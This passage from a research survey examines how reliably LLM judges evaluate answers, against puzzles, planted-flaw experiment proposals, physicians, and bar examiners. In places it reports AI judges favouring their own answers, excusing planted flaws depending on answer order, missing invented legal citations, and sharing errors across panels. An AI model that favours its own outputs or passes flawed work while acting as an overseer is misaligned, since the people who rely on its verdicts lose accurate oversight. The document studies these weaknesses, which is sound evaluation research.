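DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model. Both reasoning models far outscored GPT-4o on logic puzzles and code, where everything the judge needs is on the page. They gained much less on the knowledge questions, which come from college-level exams in subjects such as law and chemistry. Longer thought can reconstruct a deduction, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. (Mistakes in the exams' answer keys could also hold these scores down.)

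Tan and colleagues also asked four of the judges to solve the problems themselves. Overall, three of them judged about as well as they solved. GPT-4o scored 57% as judge and 55% as solver, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% and 65%. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged noticeably better than it solved, at 47% against 40%. In mathematics, judging was easier than solving, and GPT-4o scored 75% as judge against 59% as solver. In coding, all four models solved better than they judged, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. A judge that reads a program without running it has to predict what the program will do, which may be harder than writing one that works.

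Training a model specifically to judge might make its judging depend less on its ability to solve the questions. A reward model is trained to score answers, usually from examples of which answer people preferred. One built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62%, while the ordinary version of that model, prompted to judge, scored 41%. Some of the 21-point gain probably arises because a reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't lose points for giving a different verdict when the order of the answers changes.

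Models had particular trouble recognizing their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64% on pairs written by GPT-4o to 45% on pairs it wrote itself. The selection method guarantees some of this drop, because the pairs come from questions that the writing model answers inconsistently. But the same problem arises whenever a developer has a model check its own work on such questions.

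### One planted flaw

A judge can also reach the wrong verdict when it has all the knowledge it needs. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a badly designed experiment in machine learning, a subject they know well. The experiments came from papers that leading conferences had singled out for presentation, and a language model rewrote each one as a proposal of about 1,000 words. A model then made a second version with one planted flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. The flaw might let test data leak into training, or give one method more tuning than its rival. The judge reads both versions, again in both orders, and picks the sounder one.

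Claude Opus 5 judged 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs correctly in both orders. Claude Fable 5 got 79.6% of those it agreed to judge right, but it declined 7.8% of the pairs in at least one order. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 66% of the time when each order is counted separately, but only 43% in both orders. When a judge was right in only one order, it was usually the order that put the sound proposal first. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

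Most of these half-successes were not lucky guesses. A separate model read the judges' reasons and found that the more capable judges had identified the planted flaw in over 86% of such cases. But the same judge could excuse the same flaw when the order changed. For example, one proposal left certain failures out of a win rate. A judge called this a red flag in one order and praised it in the other for isolating the effect under study.

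Ebadian and colleagues read the judges' reasoning in cases where they had chosen the flawed proposal, and found several features that had won them over:

- Added detail. Judges took the more specific proposal for the more rigorous one, even when the extra detail was the flaw.
- Openness. One judge preferred a design that leaked information because the proposal disclosed the leak, which it considered better than an unspecified procedure.
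- Convention. Judges accepted a choice because it was standard practice in the field, whether or not it suited the experiment.
- The proposal's own justification, which judges repeated as if it were evidence.

A careful human reviewer might well count the first three in a proposal's favour, and they often accompany good work. They are unreliable guides when a person or a training process produces them without the good work.

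The judges were more accurate on the harder pairs when told that one of the two designs contained a flaw, and more accurate still when told the type of flaw. They therefore had much of the necessary knowledge but did not use it when asked only which design was sounder. In practice, an overseer would not know which type of flaw to name, or whether there was one. It also helped to give the judges a separate review of each design, without revealing that either had been tampered with.

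Seeing both versions of a proposal together gives the judge a large hint, because they differ in only one place. Scoring each proposal alone is closer to what an overseer usually has to do. When models did this on a scale from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and no model did better.

The benchmark's labels are imperfect too. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 items, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. In most of the rejected cases, the reviewers agreed that the design had changed but not that it had become worse. Opus 5 would have missed about 9% of the real flaws if every doubtful pair were among those it missed, and about 26% if none were. The team had also removed pairs that several models solved easily,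 which makes the judges look worse than they would on an ordinary mix of flaws. On the other hand, real proposals can have several weaknesses at once and come without a sound version for comparison, so Ebadian and colleagues regard the judges' measured accuracies as optimistic estimates for real oversight.

### Why a second judge often misses the same errors

Adding a second judge to an unreliable one helps to the extent that the second is right where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often that happens. Their first judge was Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, and the others were three LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On one test set, from HealthBench, the judges decided whether chatbot replies to health questions met particular criteria. Physicians had already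 made the same decisions.

Jev was wrong 92 times. On these items, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict as Jev in 55.8% of their attempts. To see how much of this was coincidence, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often each LLM judge made the same mistake on other replies with the same criterion and correct verdict, which gave an expected rate of 27.5%. A second judge therefore caught about 44% of Jev's errors, compared with about 72% if their mistakes had been independent.

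The overlap was worse where Jev was most confident. On 12 of its most confident HealthBench errors, the LLM judges repeated the mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of those 12 cases. Across seven other test sets of essays, dialogues and other texts, the LLM judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with 50% expected. However, the human raters had often disagreed on those sets, so some of the "errors" may be defensible verdicts. A second model of Jev's type shared fewer of its confident HealthBench errors with the LLM judges, 44% compared with 25% expected.

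Shared errors also make it less useful to have a cheap judge handle easy items and pass uncertain ones to a better model. The cheap judge never passes on its confident mistakes, and the better model would have repeated most of them anyway. These arrangements saved money, but they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points when the second model was one of these three LLM judges, even with the cut-off for passing items on chosen in hindsight.

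Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct verdict was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

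independent judges. With $k = 9$ and the measured correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. However many similar judges joined the panel, the number could not exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

On the main set of 1,000 items, the majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On a second set, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Using judges from different developers hardly helped, since the most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

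Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" judge has sometimes only sided with a minority of people. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and about two on a separate test where each pair of answers had a fixed correct choice. Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains at most a third of the shortfall. It makes little difference to an overseer whether the judges fail together because an item is hard or because they learned the same misconception, since the error goes undetected in both cases.

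A unanimous panel is thus weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63% of the time, so a split vote is a reasonable signal to look more closely or ask an expert. A panel can also help a developer who does not know which judge is best, because it will usually do better than a poorly chosen judge. But it cannot supply knowledge that all its members lack, and adding judges beyond about five barely improved Kohli's panel.

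### How far clean answers carry over

Answers that are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong are common in professional work but largely absent from JudgeBench and *No Free Labels*. JudgeBench contains only problems a program can mark. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues asked their professionals for unambiguous questions and still had to drop one case in seven. The paper's released labels include a conversation that opens with the difference between two kinds of pension plan. One annotator marked GPT-4o's answer to the follow-up question correct, while the other two were not sure.

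The direction of this bias is unclear. Questions with settled answers are more likely to appear in a model's training data, which makes the judge look better. But JudgeBench and Tampered ML deliberately collect hard cases, which makes it look worse.

In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which is closer to ordinary work, AI agents build financial spreadsheets and an LLM judge checks each one against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Developing the tasks, the rubric and the judge took about 2,100 hours in total, with help from four people with finance training. The judge agreed with the experts on most criteria, but it missed real mistakes far more often than it reported false ones. Many criteria concerned structure and format, which a spreadsheet can satisfy even when it fails the task, so the agents' scores differed much less than their pass rates.

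## LLM judges compared with clinicians

In medicine, researchers usually test LLM judges by comparing them with clinicians. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges on health tasks. Agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%, in 13 studies that reported it. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies that reported it.

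These studies set their judges different tasks. Some judges compare a short answer with a correct one, while others decide unaided which of two pieces of advice would serve a patient better. The standard of agreement also varies. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

### Marking answers with the correct one in view

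In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) built a test called MedQADE from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each of its 3,800 questions is a sentence with one gap. Five language models filled every gap, producing 19,000 answers. A panel of ten physicians and nine LLM judges marked the answers correct or incorrect, with the option to abstain.

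Both the physicians and the LLM judges had the flashcard's answer as guidance, so much of their work was deciding whether a differently worded answer meant the same thing. The instructions gave the example of a question about which vitamin is important for blood clotting, with the reference answer "vitamin K". "Phylloquinone" is correct because it is the chemical name for vitamin K, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too vague. Philipp and colleagues made sure that for four fifths of the questions, none of the five models had given the reference answer word for word.

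All ten physicians marked the answers to the same 200 questions. As a human benchmark, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash, the best LLM judge, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten, and GPT-5.4 Mini, the next best, reached 0.616. With only 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so the model may agree with the panel somewhat less than a typical physician on it does, or slightly more.

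Five of the judges had also answered the questions, which gives a rough measure of how much each one knew:

| Model | Its own answers that were correct | Kappa as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 0.595 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 56.6% | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 0.444 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.8% | 0.327 |

Gemma 3 27B got far fewer questions right than Gemini 2.5 Flash but judged almost as well. Qwen3-4B answered fewer than one in five questions correctly, yet it agreed with the physicians' majority on 79% of answers, compared with about 60% for a judge that marked everything incorrect. This fits what Krumdick and colleagues found in finance, where a correct reference answer made up for much of what a judge didn't know. The two smallest models were still clearly the worst judges, though they may also be worse at following instructions.

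Physicians abstained more often on harder questions. Philipp and colleagues grouped the questions by the physicians' own difficulty ratings, and the median physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers in the easiest group and 13.7% in the hardest. The groups are rough because the physicians agreed little about which questions were hard. Seven of the nine LLM judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and two of those seven, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. Of the other two judges, Qwen3-4B abstained on 4% of answers and Gemma 3 4B on 6%, but Qwen3-4B abstained slightly more often on the easiest questions than on the hardest.

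The best judges never abstained, perhaps because they had the reference answer. The agreement figures leave out abstentions, so each physician's figure covers only the answers that physician felt able to judge, while Gemini's also covers answers that some physicians skipped. This makes Gemini's result a little more impressive. But a judge that never abstains gives no indication of which verdicts a physician should check. Philipp and colleagues did not test whether more abstentions would have caught the judges' errors.

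Even with a reference answer, four of the five models marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Part of this difference may be general leniency, because a judge that approves more of everyone's answers would show the same pattern. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues also found that LLM judges' verdicts on French medical answers depended on where the answers came from.

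### Scoring replies against physicians' criteria

Many health questions have no single correct answer. HealthBench, the OpenAI test that Rao and Callison-Burch also used, grades replies against rubrics written by physicians. A reply earns points for each criterion the judge marks as met and loses points for doing things the rubric says it should not. Its score is the total divided by the maximum possible, so a reply that loses more points than it earns scores below zero.

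A rubric leaves less of the medical judgement to the LLM judge. For example, if a physician has written a criterion that the reply should tell the patient to go to hospital, the judge can check for this even if it cannot tell which symptoms are an emergency. It still has to decide whether vaguer advice meets the criterion.

HealthBench also includes physicians' verdicts on some replies, so researchers can check a judge against them. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) used 6,853 of these labelled items to choose a judge for evaluating a phone-based assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The physicians had marked 77% of the criteria as met. The table compares five LLM judges with a trivial judge that marks everything as met. The agreement column covers only the items on which the physicians agreed.

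| Judge | Agreement with physicians | Met criteria marked as met | Unmet criteria marked as met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 55.4% |
| Nemotron 253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 44.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 18.1% |

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest agreement but passed more than half of the criteria that physicians had marked as unmet. GPT-5 passed the fewest of these, yet its overall agreement was lower than the trivial judge's. Balanced accuracy was 70% for Maverick, 74% for Nemotron and 75% to 76% for the other three, so those three were about equally good at telling met criteria from unmet ones and differed mainly in strictness.

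Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because the share of criteria it marked as met was only 3.8 points lower than the physicians' share. That choice makes sense for estimating a system's average score. Someone trying to keep bad advice from reaching patients might prefer GPT-5, even though it rejected 30% of what the physicians accepted.

A judge's strictness also changes from one set of cases to another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 scored the same responses with the same rubrics. On the Landmark Diagnostic Cases, Gemini gave an average score of 74%, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. On difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 gave the highest scores of the three. Raising GPT-5's scores to correct for its strictness on the first set would therefore have made them too high on the second.

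On two sets of cases, the best LLM judge agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other. Claude reached 91% on emergency-room cases, compared with 88% between physicians. Gemini reached 68% on the Landmark cases, compared with 67% between physicians, but Claude and GPT-5 reached only about 30%. On the journal's cases, GPT-5 was the best judge at 87%, below the physicians' 92%. Because a different model did best on each set, a developer without physicians' scores would not have known which one to use.

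LLM judges can be especially lenient about missing information. A judge that doesn't detect what is missing from a case will accept a confident answer to it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examined whether models expressed appropriate uncertainty when they lacked facts needed for an answer. On 50 answers, all four LLM judges were more permissive than the stricter of two clinicians, and combining more judges did not make the verdicts more valid. The sample is small, and the clinicians also differed from each other.

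### Choosing the better advice without help

Judges have the least guidance when they must choose the better of two answers without a reference answer or a detailed rubric. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared a GPT-4 judge with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists on this task. The study used 25 requests for each field, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered all of them. The experts and the GPT-4 judge then chose the better answer to each request and explained their choices.

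The judge, GPT-4, agreed with the dietitians about which answer was better 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Choosing at random would give 50%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field raised these figures to 68% and 64%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

Szymanski and colleagues also asked which answer was better in particular respects:

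| Question type | Dietitians, ordinary prompt | Dietitians, expert prompt | Psychologists, ordinary prompt | Psychologists, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |
| Overall preference | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |

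The differences between question types are weak evidence. Each request came with two of these more specific questions, drawn from five types. Each type therefore had only about ten questions per field, so a single changed verdict can move a figure by ten points.

In the written explanations, GPT-4 often judged the more detailed answer to be clearer, while the experts preferred plain answers that a client could follow. One psychologist thought a long answer might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Experts also objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 did not flag. Another psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a few nonspecific symptoms. GPT-4 mostly repeated details from the request or the answers, whereas the experts drew on knowledge from their own practice.

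With its ordinary prompt, GPT-4 agreed with members of the public on 80% of the overall choices in both fields, considerably more often than it agreed with the experts. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers trained the model mainly on the preferences of people without expertise, but they did not test this explanation.

Models newer than GPT-4 have also struggled with this kind of task. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) compared AI systems' answers to questions from clinical practice. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. On Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for opposite ones, Gemini averaged 0.467, Claude 0.267 and GPT-5.5 -0.200. GPT-5.5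 strongly favoured its own answers. A jury of models scored -0.067. Swapping two closely matched systems in a short ranking can change tau considerably, so the exact values matter less than the overall lack of agreement.

### Why other studies find high agreement

Clinical summarisation is the usual example of a task on which LLM judges do well. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, models judged summaries of patients' records using PDSQI-9, a rubric already validated for human raters. Their scores agreed strongly with the human evaluators' scores, and OpenAI's o3-mini did best. This task demands relatively little outside knowledge, because a judge can compare the summary with the record. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge checked 13,290 statements about hospital stays for factual accuracy and agreed with clinicians on 89% of them. Judges of mental-health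 counselling, where the criteria were more subjective, reached 73% agreement.

Li and colleagues also describe a study in which LLM judges did poorly even on summarisation, where they were bad at detecting invented facts, repetition and incoherence in clinical summaries. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, sometimes tracked the experts' scores more closely than the judges' scores did. The studies used different models and rubrics, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

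LLM judges do best when a criterion describes something they can see in the text. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) examined whether models gave in to patients' demands in simulated emergency-care conversations. On 95 conversations, a panel of three LLM judges had a kappa of 0.957 with one clinician and 0.936 with the other, which was also the kappa between the two clinicians. The panel did worse on conversations in which the model evaded the request. One clinician put 5% of the conversations in this category and the other put 11%, but the panel never used it and counted more conversations as appropriate refusals than the clinicians did.

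The same LLM judges can agree closely with humans on one criterion and poorly on another. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations…* (2026), three LLMs judged replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The kappa between their majority vote and the human consensus was 0.74 overall, but ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes". Deciding whether a reply embellishes something takes more interpretation than checking it for a referral.

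*Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams and colleagues) compared five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria and found a similar unevenness. According to *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of these criteria, and combining the judges helped little. A high overall score can therefore hide criteria on which a judge is unreliable. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues of real cases from several medical centres, in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators.

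Bokov and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as a judge to score second opinions on difficult published cases from 0 to 3. Six physicians provided reference scores, and the team used an automated search to look for the instructions that brought the judge's scores closest to the physicians' on each criterion. On cases held back for validation, the judge's average error fell from 1.22 points to 0.63 for factual grounding and from 0.89 to 0.50 for the management plan. Its error on safety rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.07.

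The judge's largest error, 1.67 points, was on the quality of the final clinical conclusion, and better instructions did not reduce it. A judge that always gave 1.5 would be off by at most 1.5 points, although the reported error may include penalties for missing scores. The judge saw the confirmed diagnosis only for this criterion. A reference answer helps much less when it covers only part of what the judge must assess. The diagnosis settles whether the conclusion named the right disease, but the criterion also covered clarity, use of evidence and appropriate uncertainty.

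How well a judge appears to do also depends on the human benchmark. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of LLMs scored diagnoses of hospital patients. Its scores were closer to the original expert panels' scores than those of a second group of human raters. The second group rescored only 30 cases, while the jury's comparison covered 300. The result suggests that the jury was a good substitute for these panels, but not that it was right when they disagreed.

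### Disagreement is not a measure of missing knowledge

Most of these studies do not vary how much a judge knows, so they cannot show how much of the disagreement with clinicians comes from a knowledge gap. Some of it clearly has other causes. Telling GPT-4 to act as a dietitian moved its verdicts slightly closer to the dietitians', although the instruction added no knowledge of dietetics. In Bokov and colleagues' study, better instructions halved the judge's error on factual grounding without a change of model. A judge may know all the relevant medicine and still apply the scale more strictly than physicians do, or prefer longer explanations.

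High agreement can also hide a lack of knowledge, as the weaker models in MedQADE show. Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the concepts had been altered. The judge had the same medical knowledge in both cases, but the second task may have depended on it more.

A direct test would repeat Krumdick and colleagues' finance experiment with medical questions. MedQADE already contains much of the material needed, because five of its judges answered all the questions they later marked. Li and colleagues know of no large controlled comparison that keeps the clinical task fixed while varying the judge's design, prompt or access to sources.

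Studies that vary the expertise of human raters are also rare. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians scored analyses of medical cases, some of them in their own specialty. Specialists gave slightly lower scores than non-specialists, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even the non-specialists were physicians, so the difference in knowledge was much smaller than that between a physician and a patient.

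## LLM judges compared with lawyers and bar examiners

A legal answer can reach the right conclusion and still deserve a poor mark, because a lawyer must also show which rule leads to it. An LLM judging legal work must therefore assess the reasoning and the cited authorities as well as the conclusion.

### An omitted section in Thai bar answers

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 LLM judges score the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The answers came from five participants, one of which was Claude 4.6 Opus. The examiners were lawyers qualified to mark the real exam, and they had written the questions and reference answers. Nobody told them that AI models were taking part. Every examiner and LLM judge received the question, the official grading regulation, the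 reference answer and the participant's answer.

The regulation gives up to ten points, depending on whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct final answer earns 0 to 1 point with unusable reasoning, 5 to 6 with acceptable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning. The regulation does not specify how to classify reasoning that reaches the right result but omits the decisive section of the statute.

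Three of the 15 answers had this gap, all on the same question about company directors' authority. Part of the question was whether Arctic Cooling could demand the price of some refrigerators from Jipatha Electricals. One participant correctly concluded that it could, citing Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the general rule on when a change of directors binds outsiders. The participant also discussed good faith but did not cite Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception, which is decisive in the reference answer.

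The table shows the scores for this answer, for the other two with the same gap, and on average for the remaining 12.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second answer with the gap | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third answer with the gap | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
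| Average of the other 12 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

Examiner A rated the example's reasoning unusable because it lacked the decisive section. Examiners B and C rated it good because the participant had dealt with the substance of the exception, though without naming it. The three leading models rated it acceptable, the category in between.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also handles several raters and numerical scores. On the 12 answers without the gap, alpha was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the three leading models. With the other three answers included, it fell to 0.36 among the examiners but only to 0.77 among the models.

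Akarajaradwong and colleagues overstate agreement when they call it universal where the regulation is explicit. The examiners gave one of the 12 answers scores of 3, 4 and 6. Scores also varied across the wider group of LLM judges. DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale gave the 12 answers an average of 4.7, and GPT-5.5 Pro gave them an average of 7.4.

On the three answers with the gap, 22 of the 26 LLM judges averaged at least 5, which the study counts as agreeing with the lenient majority. Three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came near examiner A, but the study counts no model as reproducing the strict reading.

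Some of these averages do not depend on how the judge read the regulation. Claude Haiku 4.5's average was in the middle because it gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini criticised the reasoning in the three answers but still gave them 7.5 to 8, apparently because their conclusions were right. GPT-5.4 Nano gave two of them 1 and 0.5 for the same reason as examiner A, but gave the example 5.5.

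### Missing expertise or a different reading?

The disagreement among the examiners looks like a legitimate difference of interpretation. All three were qualified, they agreed that the conclusions were correct, and the regulation allows both views. Examiner B had also marked all 50 participants' answers to this question, so B's lenient view is very unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with it.

The reason for the models' leniency is less clear. The three leading models named the missing section in all nine of their explanations, but they needed no legal knowledge to do so because the reference answer identified it. Across the 15 answers, alpha among these three models was 0.77 with the reference answer and 0.47 without it. A model may also reach a lenient score in a different way from an examiner. Checking a conclusion against a reference answer is easy, but deciding how much a missing citation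 matters takes a sense of professional standards.

Eight of the judges had also sat the exam, which allows a rough test of whether knowing more law makes a judge stricter. The three strongest, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 16 to 20 points out of 30 as candidates and gave the three disputed answers an average of 5.9. The three weakest scored 8 or 9 points and gave the same answers an average of 7.3. The stronger candidates therefore marked somewhat more strictly, though eight models are too few to settle the question. Even the average from the three strongest was far above examiner A's 1.3.

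The majority was only two of three examiners, and a larger panel might have divided differently. If the 26 models had split in the same proportion, eight or nine would have been strict. Nearly all of them chose the lenient reading, but this is weak evidence for it because different models' verdicts are far from independent.

A developer who chooses the judge that best matches the examiners' average score will tend to choose a lenient one. Its grades won't show that a qualified examiner would have failed some of the answers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest looking for gaps in the grading rules beforehand and testing judges against each defensible reading of them.

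### Polish judgments that cited the wrong law

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) found leniency that is much harder to defend. The researchers entered GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, in the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models took the exam after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits, and the researchers submitted the models' answers without corrections.

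The exam began with 50 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 got 74% right and Bielik 70%. Claude answered only 30 questions in time and got 20 right. The models then had to write a judgment on a set of facts. Unlike the human candidates, they could search earlier rulings and legal commentary. A pass required at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

The official examining committee graded the judgments by its usual standards, with 90 points for substance and 10 for language. Karp and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to grade the same judgments, giving it the correct legal analysis and criteria drawn from the committee's documents.

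| Author of the judgment | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three judgments, but GPT-4o's scores would have put them all far above the pass mark. The models cited articles that did not exist and applied real ones to the wrong issues. GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem, and Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal. GPT-4o overlooked most of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found.

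GPT-4o was more lenient than the committee and also distinguished less between good and bad judgments. Lowering each of its totals by 63 points would bring its average down to the committee's, but the three judgments would then score 25, 27 and 22, compared with the committee's 37, 30 and 8. The committee scored the best judgment 29 points above the one it considered almost worthless, while GPT-4o scored it only 3 points above.

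In the finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, a correct reference answer largely made up for gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge, but here the correct analysis did not prevent gross errors. This is probably because a judgment contains many separate claims. An LLM judge can easily compare one expense figure with another, but to grade a judgment it must check whether each cited article exists, what it provides and whether it applies to the facts. An analysis of the correct solution will not necessarily mention every article that a model might invent.

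The judgments were also written in convincing legal language. Karp and colleagues report that they at first seemed legally valid even to the examining committee, which found the faults only on closer reading. A reader who does not know procurement law would have no obvious reason to read that closely.

The study has only three judgments and one LLM judge, a model from 2024. Judging by its comments, the committee knew it was grading AI output, which might have made it harsher. Karp and colleagues did not test how much procurement law GPT-4o knew, so its leniency may not come from a knowledge gap alone. But these limitations can hardly explain differences of 51 to 77 points, or a score of 28 out of 30 for citations that the committee considered worthless.

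### Marking against a lawyer's solution

Lawyers can make the comparison easier by marking the parts of a solution that matter. Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) did this in *GREEKBARBENCH*, a test built from Greek bar exam questions. In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with acid from a mislabelled bottle. In the reference answer, the assistant is liable for negligence under Article 914 of the Civil Code, and the dermatologist is liable as her employer under Article 922.

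The judge scores each answer separately for its account of the facts, cited articles and analysis. In the simpler version, the judge receives the reference answer and general instructions. In the more detailed version, lawyers have also highlighted the passages relevant to each score and, within them, the few words that a correct answer must cover, so the judge doesn't have to work out which points are essential.

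Chlapanis and colleagues compared LLM judges with two licensed lawyers who scored AI systems' answers to 87 questions. The comparison used soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely a judge matches the lawyers on which of two systems is better and how certain that ranking is. A perfect match scores 1.

| Judge | Reference answer only | With highlighted passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.72 | 0.86 |
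| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Agreement between the two lawyers was 0.85, so the best judges matched their combined scores about as well as one lawyer matched the other. Highlighting helped the stronger judges, but two of the weaker ones did worse with it, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions. It made little difference for two other judges.

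These results show that an LLM judge can rank systems much as lawyers do, which is easier than catching a particular wrong answer. A judge that gave every system the same number of undeserved points could still get a perfect score on this measure. The lawyers who graded the answers had also highlighted the passages, so the judges had guidance from the people they were supposed to match.

In *GPBAM*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) asked models to write full legal opinions on 81 German public-law cases. Three LLM judges scored each opinion against a reference solution, and the median became the final score. To test the scale, the researchers also submitted the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a copy of the case facts, which scored 100, 0 and 0. But answers that copy the solution or have nothing to do with it are the easiest to grade.

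The researchers call these the easy cases, because a judge with the reference solution can spot an answer to a different case without any legal judgement. Real opinions fall in between, and the judges scored them less consistently. The three judges' average scores for Claude Opus 5's opinions were 70, 74 and 90.

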